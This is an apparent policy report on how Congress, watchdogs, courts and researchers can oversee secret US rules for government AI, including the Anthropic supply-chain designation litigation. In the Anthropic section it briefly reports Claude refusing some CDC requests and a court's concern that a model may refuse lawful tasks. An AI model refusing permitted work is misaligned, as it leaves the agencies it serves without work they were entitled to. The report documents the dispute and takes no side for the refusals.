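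The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would put the existing weapons review into statute and spell out what human judgment requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, and ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

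The records and the repository may be more useful to Congress than the general language on human judgment, because investigators could ask for them. The bill assigns the checking to the department's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The House version mostly tells the department to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit that monitors federal agencies, reports that the House passed its bill 216–212 on 22 July, while an attempt to bring the Senate's bill to the floor failed on a 50–46 vote. The chambers could still negotiate a final text from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft. No enacted version was on record in early December, so the Senate safeguards were still proposals.

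### Three bills on frontier models

Other members want to regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. Three prominent proposals in December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
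| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Revised bill, not law | Introduced, not law | Discussion draft |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It proposed uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, partly to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

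SAFE, which goes furthest, would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require people to stay involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but object that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. They see MONITOR as a formal version of what the administration already does. Making that practice law would be an improvement in one respect, because companies and voters could read the law behind an approval and officials would have to stay within it. The threshold could still be secret unless Congress required otherwise.

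As described, the proposals deal with developers and would do little to reveal a classified annex written for soldiers. Congress also has little time left to pass them, because unfinished bills die when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

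### Approving deployments one by one

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress ban the government from using AI in listed *protected use cases*, which could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. To use a system for one of these purposes, the President would have to send Congress a detailed proposal and get a law passed to allow it. This is meant to turn congressional gridlock to Congress's advantage, since the ban would stay in place if no law passed.

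LawAI reasons that soldiers and civil servants restrain the government today because they have to obey the law, can go to prison, and sometimes refuse orders. An AI system that did the work of a whole department might simply follow orders. The Senate already votes on the people who run departments, so LawAI argues that Congress should also vote on systems that could matter as much. LawAI also doubts that Congress can foresee every design choice, and thinks judging one finished proposal would be easier.

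Suppose the FBI wanted a system that combined purchased data, camera footage and tax records to look for crimes. It could develop and test a prototype without seeking separate permission, because the scheme authorizes testing in advance. It would then tell Congress who would operate the system, what they could do with it and how the tests had gone. Congress might approve it for fraud cases only, for two years, with monthly reports. Officials who deliberately used it without approval could face criminal penalties.

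The obvious objection to requiring congressional approval is that it could be too slow. If approval took nine months and the developer released a new model every three months, Congress would be voting on a system three versions out of date. LawAI proposes letting Congress approve some changes in advance, such as security fixes, while banning extensions to riskier uses. This would probably work for software updates. It would work less well when a new underlying model behaves differently, because someone, presumably in the executive branch, would have to decide whether the change is routine.

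To judge a classified AI system, Congress would need people who understood it and were allowed to see it. LawAI therefore wants a new congressional AI office with cleared staff, secure computers and separate teams for each party. But a public law approving the system might reveal what it does, and if Congress moved the law's conditions into a classified annex, it would be making secret law itself. Congress could at least publish who may use the system and what is forbidden, and put only technical details in the annex.

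Passing the original ban would also be hard, because the President could veto it and two-thirds of both chambers would then have to override him. Once the ban was law, deadlock in Congress would keep AI out of the protected areas, so the President would have to bargain. The list of candidates is also mostly domestic, so it would leave out AI that picks targets abroad. The proposal seems best suited to a few large domestic systems, where a delay of several months would do little harm compared with the damage from abuse.

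### Official watchdogs

Congress also relies on full-time watchdogs to check the agencies. GAO is the most independent of them, because it works for Congress and the President cannot fire its head. It can sue an agency for records, but not for those about activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Its work on AI reflects this limit, as it has had some success with the Defense Department but never similar success with presidential directives. In 2023 it found that the department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, and its October 2026 report compared weapons projects with the department's own published guidelines.

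Inspectors general work inside the agencies and see much more than outside overseers do. They are entitled to their agency's records, and many can read compartmented material. The Defense Secretary can stop an investigation by the department's inspector general for national security reasons, but must explain the decision to Congress. A 2020 audit by the inspector general's office found that several of the department's AI projects had not consistently protected their data. The inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA later jointly examined how the NSA was adopting AI. They did not publish their report, though Congress may have learned a good deal from it.

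The independence of inspectors general suffered badly in January 2025, when Trump fired about 17 of them in one night. One was Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who had earlier held the same post at the NSA. The law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the firings were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could fire them again after giving proper notice.

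Inspector general offices still function, and some of the people in them will still criticise those they work for. In December 2025 the Defense Department's acting inspector general published a critical report on Secretary Hegseth's use of a messaging app to discuss military strikes. But an inspector general who wants to examine a secret presidential rule has to consider that the president who issued it can fire them.

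The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is in worse condition. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member and no quorum. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that summer. Without a quorum, the board cannot start new investigations or adopt a report like the one that helped end the phone records programme, though in 2025 its staff did publish a study of facial recognition at airports. Even with all its members, the board deals only with counterterrorism, so a cyber benchmark or a rule for battlefield weapons would probably be outside its remit.

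Congress may also learn of problems from employees. An intelligence worker who sees something seriously wrong can report an *urgent concern* to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The employee can also go to the committees directly, after telling the agency and following instructions on how to contact them securely. Reprisals, including the removal of a security clearance, are illegal.

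These steps failed in 2019 over a complaint about Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and public pressure forced its release. Trump fired the inspector general in April 2020.

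The definition of "urgent concern" is the bigger obstacle to complaints about secret rules. It covers illegal acts, serious abuses and false statements to Congress, but expressly excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Suppose an analyst learned that a classified annex let commanders skip the human check on AI-selected targets. If the President's lawyers had approved the exception, a complaint that it was reckless might count as a difference of opinion. Employees of defence contractors have separate protection when they report lawbreaking or gross mismanagement to Congress, but it does not cover work for the intelligence agencies.

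### Whether the chain of command is enough

NSPM-11 relies mostly on accountability inside the chain of command, and there is a serious case for this. Commanders understand the weapons they use, can react in minutes and face court-martial if they break the rules. When one person is responsible, it is harder to blame a machine or a committee. Internal pressure also has a precedent in 2004, when a revolt by officials inside the executive branch forced Bush to change his surveillance programme after more than two years of briefings to Congress had failed to do so.

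But the revolt worked because Goldsmith and Comey had read the rule and were prepared to resign over it. Fewer people may be in that position if AI takes over the work of the analysts and lawyers who would otherwise object. Firings could also make the remaining officials more cautious about objecting. POGO asked Congress to require the administration to justify firing generals, and Field reports that some lawmakers see recent firings of military leaders as political.

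Nguyen and Horowitz support the memorandum's emphasis on commanders' responsibility, but both also want Congress involved. Horowitz reports growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound even by rules Congress sets. That would weaken statutes as well as internal discipline.

The chain of command is much better at enforcing a rule than at fixing a bad one, because the person at the top wrote the rule. A commander who used a secret exception to skip the check on a target would have obeyed orders, so an investigation inside the military could clear everyone involved.

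## What courts can review

Federal judges can order an agency to stop what it is doing, and the President can't fire them. But they decide only the cases that people bring, and anyone who sues over a secret AI rule has to get past several obstacles before a judge will consider whether the rule is lawful.

### Proving an injury

A plaintiff first needs *standing*, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. People affected by a secret programme often can't show this because they don't know what the government did to them.

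In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged the 2008 surveillance law. They regularly spoke to people abroad whom the NSA might well target, and some had paid to travel to meetings because they no longer trusted the phone. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. It required a "certainly impending" injury, and it thought the plaintiffs' claimed injury depended on five guesses: that officials would target their contacts, would use this law, would get the surveillance court's approval, would intercept the contacts' communications, and would catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. The Court did not accept the travel costs as an injury because the plaintiffs had chosen to pay them.

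This is a demanding test. If each of the five steps had an independent 80 percent chance of happening, the chance of all five would be about a third, which most people would call a serious risk.

After *Clapper*, people with better proof could still sue. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York let the American Civil Liberties Union challenge the phone records programme, because the order Snowden leaked covered the group's own phone company. The judges then held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, a question they would probably never have reached without the leak.

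### Finding a right to sue

An injured person also needs a law that lets them sue. NSPM-11 doesn't give them that right, since it ends with a clause stating that it creates no enforceable rights, and courts generally accept such clauses. Someone who proved that an analyst had ignored the memorandum's ban on "unauthorized" surveillance would not win on that ground alone.

The clause can't cancel rights that come from other sources, though. A plaintiff may rely on the Constitution, or on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people harmed by an agency's action ask a judge to set it aside. Courts also usually make agencies follow their own published regulations. Publication therefore helps plaintiffs in court, because they can hold an agency to a procedure only if they know what it is.

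In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court made it very hard to sue individual federal officials for damages over constitutional violations, especially where national security is involved. Most plaintiffs can hope only for a court order telling officials to stop or to reconsider their decision.

### Presidents and export controls

The Administrative Procedure Act covers agencies, and in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) the Supreme Court held that the President is not an agency under the Act. Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter*, the Court refused to review a President's decision to close a naval shipyard because the statute left the choice to him. It added that an allegation that a President exceeded his statutory authority is not automatically a constitutional claim.

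Neither case protects the officials who carry out a President's orders. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the owners sued his Commerce Secretary and won. A company could similarly sue the Defense Secretary over something he did under NSPM-11.

But the official must have taken a final action with legal consequences. The NSA director's finding that a model is a covered frontier model might not qualify. EO 14409 describes the review as voluntary, so government lawyers could argue that the finding requires nothing of the developer, even if the developer would be afraid to ignore it.

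Export controls are even harder to challenge. The 2018 statute behind the June letter to Anthropic exempts the Commerce Department's work under it from APA review, so a company can't use the APA to argue that such a letter was arbitrary or badly explained. FedEx argued more narrowly that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. In *FedEx v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the Washington appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, held that it could review that claim only for an obvious excess of power, and FedEx lost. A judge would therefore probably let stand Commerce's view that using a model over the internet is an export unless it was plainly wrong, even if the company's reading was somewhat better. Companies can still bring constitutional claims.

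### Deference on security judgments

Judges who do rule on the substance tend to accept officials' predictions about danger. Government lawyers most often cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance because of old convictions and a drinking problem. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for the denial. It said courts had traditionally been reluctant to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

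*Egan* is narrower than its reputation suggests. It dealt with one board's powers under one statute, and it leaves Congress free to provide for review. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided the same year, the Supreme Court held that a CIA employee dismissed after telling the agency he was gay could bring constitutional claims, but couldn't use the APA to challenge the director's judgement.

It is less clear what judges should do when they suspect that security is not the real reason for a decision. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a travel ban based on its official justification, despite the President's hostile remarks about Muslims. A year later, it blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official reason "seems to have been contrived". Just Security points out that the Court didn't have to reconcile the two cases, because one was about foreign affairs and the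 other about ordinary administration. A case about an agency using a security power against an American AI company would fall somewhere between the two.

### When the evidence is a secret

The government can also keep evidence out of a case under the state secrets privilege. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court held that a department head may withhold evidence after personally considering it, if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. Once a judge is satisfied that this danger exists, the plaintiff's need for the evidence cannot overcome the privilege.

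The justices in *Reynolds* did not read the report. The government declassified it decades later, and relatives found that it described poor maintenance and, in their view, contained no secrets about the equipment. The decision does not forbid judges from reading such documents, and it requires them to probe the secrecy claim further when a plaintiff badly needs the evidence. A case can also continue without the document if the plaintiff can prove it with other evidence.

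A leak does not necessarily make a classified directive easier for courts to review. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his torture at a secret site in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already reported the site's location, but the Supreme Court held that the government could still refuse to confirm it, because confirmation by insiders could damage relations with foreign intelligence services. The Court left some room for a request about his treatment that didn't reveal the location. If somebody leaked the AI annex, the government could similarly refuse to confirm in court that the text was genuine.

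In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), Muslims in California sued over an informant the FBI had sent into their mosques. FISA lets a judge examine surveillance evidence in private, and they argued that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It did not decide whether people in their position could use the procedure at all, or whether a successful privilege claim should end the whole lawsuit or only remove some evidence.

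AI companies that do classified work may be unable to get a contract dispute decided in court. Since *Totten v. United States* (1876), courts have refused to hear disputes over secret espionage contracts. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy and two aircraft makers disagreed about who was to blame for a failed stealth plane. The companies' defence depended on secrets, so the Supreme Court left each side with the money it already had. Courts could treat an AI developer the same way if its classified contract led to a dispute about a secret rule.

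### Cases where review has worked

Plaintiffs do better when they challenge how officials reached a decision. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases, advised against the deal, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. A statute barred courts from reviewing his decision.

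In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that it could review the government's procedure despite the statutory bar on judicial review. Ralls had lost property, so the Constitution entitled it to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond to that evidence. The judges did not require the government to reveal anything classified or consider whether the wind farms were dangerous. The case settled, and Ralls did not keep the projects.

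The rule has also helped other companies. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to Hesai, a Chinese technology company on the Defense Department's public list of Chinese military companies, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's case. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back for a fairer procedure but left Hesai on the list in the meantime.

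In TikTok's lawsuit, judges had to decide how to handle evidence that one side couldn't see. The company was challenging a 2024 law that would ban the app unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The government filed classified material with the D.C. Circuit and withheld it from TikTok's lawyers. The court upheld the law in December 2024 based only on the public filings. The Supreme Court did the same in January 2025 and stated that its analysis made no reference to the classified evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased about this, because secret evidence raises obvious constitutional problems.

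TikTok still lost, and neither court ruled that secret evidence is improper. In cases about foreign terrorist groups, the D.C. Circuit has accepted classified evidence that the groups never saw, which a statute allows. The TikTok rulings are better read as showing that judges can decide a major security case on the public record, at least when that record is strong enough for the government to win.

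### Letting somebody see the evidence

When the public record isn't enough, a judge can read the secret material in private. This is quick and protects the secret, but the judge hears only the government's side. If a setup error had inflated a model's score on the NSA's classified benchmark, the developer's engineers might spot it in an hour, but a judge reading the report alone would probably miss it, because the report would show only the score and an official's signature.

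Another method is to show the material to a plaintiff's lawyer who has a security clearance. Lawyers for Guantánamo prisoners have worked this way for years, and in 2012 a federal appeals court criticised the Treasury for freezing a charity's assets without considering this method or an unclassified summary. The lawyer can attack the government's reasoning but usually can't discuss the secret information with the client, who may be the only person who knows why it is wrong. The executive branch also grants the clearances. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he had quarrelled with. Judges struck down four such orders that year, but a firm might still hesitate to take a case that annoys the White House.

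Since 2015 the US surveillance court has been able to appoint an adviser from a panel of outsiders with security clearances, who can argue against the government when an application raises a new or significant legal question. But the judges can decide that an adviser isn't needed, and an adviser has no client to supply facts. Britain goes further by appointing *special advocates* to represent a person in closed hearings, though they generally may not discuss the case with that person after reading the secret material. For AI, the most useful adviser would probably be an engineer with a security clearance, since even a good lawyer could miss an error in a benchmark.

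### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The largest court fight over military AI so far began over contract terms that prohibited the use of Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the models since 2024, always under these terms. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found in her ruling that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the limits and couldn't see how the defence department used Claude. The department had not worried about the limits before. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

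That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new internal platform, the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth maintained that no supplier should have a veto over the military.

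On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

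Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

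Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because one of the statutes sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a page in Clearinghouse's database of lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges at the May hearing doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth.

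Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favor. A month later, the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| Whose sabotage it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
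| Evidence of a risk | None specific to Anthropic except distrust | Ample, because built-in restrictions had blocked government tasks |
| Free speech | Punishment for public criticism | Exclusion for refusing an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Notice was due first, as nothing was urgent | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation stands |

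The two rulings reached different results under different statutes, so a higher court could uphold both. Lin relied heavily on the word "adversary" and read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, not at an open argument about a contract. Section 4713 doesn't use that word in its definition, and it lets an agency act first and give notice later if the need is urgent.

The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the same two incidents. In one, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found that, before any designation, Amodei had told the department he had no objection. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the episode had left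 the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

Lin seems to have the stronger argument about remote control. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but the company gave detailed evidence that it can't do either once the department has installed the model, and the government stopped defending the claim. The D.C. Circuit's worry is harder to dismiss, because a model that nobody can alter after delivery may still refuse a task. But the department tests each model before using it and could buy another one. The government's case is weakest in claiming that an openly disclosed restriction counts as "sabotage" or "manipulation". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary on key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

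Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer accepts her point that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security."

Some of the government's measures failed simply because its lawyers had to defend them in court. They conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. They also told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for other work under the section 3252 designation, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Contractors who had read only Hegseth's post would have thought they could not.

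In early December 2026 Anthropic had won one case and was losing the other. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) pointed out that Lin's judgment left the section 4713 designation in place, so the Defense Department could still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. The judgment also doesn't require the department to buy anything. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it was losing. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, but no decision was on record two weeks later.

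### What the judges saw and left undecided

The evidence in this case was public. Lin noted that the government had filed its whole record on the open docket, and the list of D.C. Circuit filings up to late August shows nothing sealed or classified. The record was also thin, with all the reasoning behind the section 3252 designation in Michael's four-page memo, which Anthropic saw only after it had sued. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it didn't receive the determination it was challenging there, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

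The case might have gone very differently if Hegseth had kept his reasons secret. Section 3252 lets the Secretary limit disclosure of a designation, and it then bars review "in any Federal court". An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that the bar may block review only of the decision to withhold information, and that Anthropic had other ways around it. Even so, Anthropic would have had to overcome the bar before a judge considered anything else. After this case, a Secretary may choose to disclose less to make a designation harder to challenge.

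Lin could also hold the department to public rules, and found that it had violated two of them. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment in this case came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. The statute requires the Secretary to tell committees of Congress which milder measures he considered, but he mentioned none in his six identical letters. If these requirements had been in a classified annex, Anthropic would not have known to complain.

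Neither court had to decide whether the military may lawfully use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that choose their own targets, because Anthropic was challenging its exclusion. Government lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, and in 2001 they did so in a secret opinion that set aside FISA. A company could therefore agree to "all lawful uses" without knowing which uses it had agreed to.

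Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no power to order every agency to drop a supplier, because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. She did not rule on Anthropic's argument that the government had discriminated against the company's viewpoint. Another company could raise both arguments again.

### Three plaintiffs

Suppose a developer, a traveller and a newspaper each go to court over secret AI rules. The developer has received a private letter restricting exports of its model, an intelligence agency's AI system has flagged the traveller as a suspected terrorist, and the newspaper is asking for the classified annex to NSPM-11.

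| Obstacle | Developer | Traveller | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Easy to show from lost sales | Hard to show unless something visible happens | Easy to show from the refusal |
| Right to sue | Constitution, or a plain excess of power | Constitution, or the APA if an agency has acted | Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) |
| Deference | Strong on the danger, weaker on procedure | Strong on the danger, weaker on procedure | Strong on what is classified |
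| Evidence | Probably the unclassified part | May be privileged | The annex itself, which a judge may read privately |
| Likely result | Reasons and a chance to reply | Dismissal, or a correction years later | A refusal or a heavily redacted text |

The developer would get furthest in court because it knows about the letter, has lost money and can afford good lawyers. It would argue that *Ralls* entitles it to the unclassified evidence, though Commerce could reply that a company has no property right in exporting. A judge would be very unlikely to decide that the model is safe. Time may be the bigger problem. Lin took 17 days to suspend the measures against Anthropic, while the June export letter lasted 18 days. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide. If Commerce withdraws a letter before the ruling, its lawyers will ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot, and the developer will have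 to show that the same thing could happen again.

The traveller may never get his case into court. If the flag only leads analysts to read more of his messages, he won't know, and under *Clapper*, a guess won't give him standing to sue. A refused boarding pass would give him an injury he can prove. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was in that position in 2005 when police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport. She sued the next year and won in January 2014, after a trial that went ahead even though the government had claimed the state secrets privilege. An FBI agent had filled in a form incorrectly, which a judge could understand once somebody found the form. If an AI model had produced the suspicion from thousands of data points, the agency itself might be unable to say what went wrong.

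He would have a better chance if prosecutors charged him with a crime, since they must disclose certain kinds of surveillance they use as evidence. But no federal statute specifically requires them to reveal that an AI system picked him out in the first place.

The newspaper could get into court most easily, because anyone can sue under FOIA when an agency refuses their request. It would ask the Defense Department for its copy of the annex, since the National Security Council isn't subject to the act. The department could argue, as the judge reasoned in EPIC's case, that the White House still controls the document. It could also rely on the exemption for classified information, where judges accept a plausible explanation from officials. Because the annex was announced in NSPM-11, the department would find it harder to refuse to discuss it at all, but could still decline to say whether anyone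 had finished it.

The newspaper has the best chance of getting part of the text. Agencies must release any portion they can reasonably separate from the secrets, and officials' public statements sometimes weaken the government's case for secrecy. In 2014 a federal appeals court ordered the government to give The New York Times most of a secret legal memo on killing an American citizen with a drone, because officials had already defended the same reasoning in public. If the Defense Secretary described the annex's limits in a speech, the newspaper could make a similar argument for releasing those paragraphs.

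If someone leaked a directive's classified annex to a newspaper, the government would have to meet a heavy burden to block publication. It failed to meet that burden in 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. The leaker would not have this protection and could go to prison.

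## What outside researchers can find out and how to measure what is hidden

A newspaper that sues for a classified annex may wait years and receive only a few paragraphs. Researchers often learn more, and sooner, from records that officials and companies produce for other reasons, such as contract notices and court filings. These records can show that a rule exists, who has to apply it and sometimes what effect it had, but they seldom contain the rule itself.

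### Official records

The easiest place to start is a directive's own list of deadlines. In NSPM-11, the White House set eleven tasks due within 90 or 120 days. The list shows only what the President ordered, but outsiders can work out when each task was due and look for evidence that officials carried it out. Some tasks are hard to carry out in secret. For example, the order to create a reserve of AI experts from outside government should eventually lead to recruitment notices. Others, like the order to share data and models across classified networks, might leave no public trace.

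A directive's public text can also reveal something about its classified annex. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of 12 August, sets up a programme in which private companies hack foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. The public text requires officials to write the programme's workflow, and the procedure for ensuring that it hits only permitted targets, "in conformance with the classified annex", so the annex must contain standing rules on both subjects. NSPM-11 has only one sentence about its annex, which doesn't support any such inference.

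Contract notices show what an agency wants to buy. In August 2026, a public notice invited ideas from companies for a system to replace the military's manual process for classifying information. It listed high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a leaked memo of 5 October that ordered a small trial of such a system within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system is meant to become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. Software could then influence which rules about AI the public may read.

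Budgets and contract awards show researchers how much money is committed or authorized. In May 2025, the Defense Department raised the ceiling on its contract for Palantir's Maven targeting system to nearly $1.3 billion, which suggests that it expected to rely heavily on Maven. But a ceiling is the most the department can spend under the contract, and actual spending may be lower. The award also doesn't show what an officer must check before acting on Maven's recommendations, and classified contracts don't appear in the public databases.

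Civilian agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The combined inventory for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries, about twice as many as the year before. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed the Japanese company NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that immigration agents had been using since the previous spring. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their individual uses, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems, so the inventories are least useful for the systems that secret directives govern. A use could also disappear from the list because an agency had reclassified the system, even if the agency was still using it.

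Inspectors general's reviews can provide stronger evidence than any of these records, because inspectors can compare an agency's internal files with its rules. Their published work can still give a biased picture, since they choose what to examine and are limited in what they can publish. They report to Congress twice a year and list their finished work, so outsiders may learn the title of a report they can't read. This is roughly what happened with the joint review of how the NSA was adopting AI.

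### What a records request can reach

Under FOIA, an agency has 20 working days to decide on a request, though complicated requests usually take months or years. Someone who asked for the EO 14409 framework on 4 August 2026, the day after a White House official confirmed it was finished, should have had an answer by 1 September. If the agency refuses or doesn't reply, the requester can appeal and then sue.

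FOIA requests have revealed information about AI policy. In September 2019, EPIC sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI. The commission argued that FOIA did not cover it, but a judge disagreed that December. The commission then had to release records, including slides from May 2019 that described state surveillance as one of the best early customers for China's AI companies. This let the public see the commission's thinking while it was still writing its recommendations, about a year after the presentation.

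Even a request for an annex can succeed. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) describes an October 2017 directive on sharing information about people whom officials consider a threat. The White House published the directive but not its annex, which listed the categories of people. EPIC asked three departments for the annex, and the White House later posted it on its website. The request may not have been the reason. Still, some annexes stay private only because nobody has published them, and asking for one takes little effort.

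Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, argues that EO 14409 leaves no way to get the benchmark's criteria or results through FOIA, no role for GAO and no required unclassified report to Congress. Hickok is right about the report. The claims about FOIA and GAO are too strong as statements of law, though the FOIA claim may prove nearly true in practice.

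EO 14409 doesn't mention FOIA, and a President can't repeal an act of Congress by executive order. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are all agencies under the Act. The order directed them to create the benchmark and the framework themselves, so it should be harder to argue that the White House controls these records than it was with NSPD-54. GAO's power to audit agencies also comes from statute. A committee could ask GAO to examine how CISA carried out its part of the order, although GAO's limited access to intelligence records would still be an obstacle.

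But a requester still has to get past the exemptions, and the result depends on which record they want:

- The test questions and the threshold are classified, so a request for them would very probably fail under the exemption for properly classified records.
- Scores for particular models may also be classified, and companies could object that they are confidential business information.
- The number of models reviewed might be obtainable. A separate statute lets the NSA withhold information about its activities, so CISA or the Treasury would be a better place to ask.
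- The framework is the best target, since the official who refused to publish it described it as unclassified.

Agencies would probably respond to a request for the framework by arguing that it reflects internal advice or confidential discussions with companies. The argument about internal advice is weak, because the document is finished and officials have already explained it to companies. Confidentiality might protect some passages, but probably not the whole text. Requesting the framework is also risky, because Obama's order on classification lets senior officials classify a document after somebody requests it, if the government hasn't already released it to the public.

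Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can be informative, because judges usually require the agency to list the documents it is withholding and explain why. The list can give titles, dates and page counts, which is close to the index that Conyers never received.

### Companies, courts and leaks

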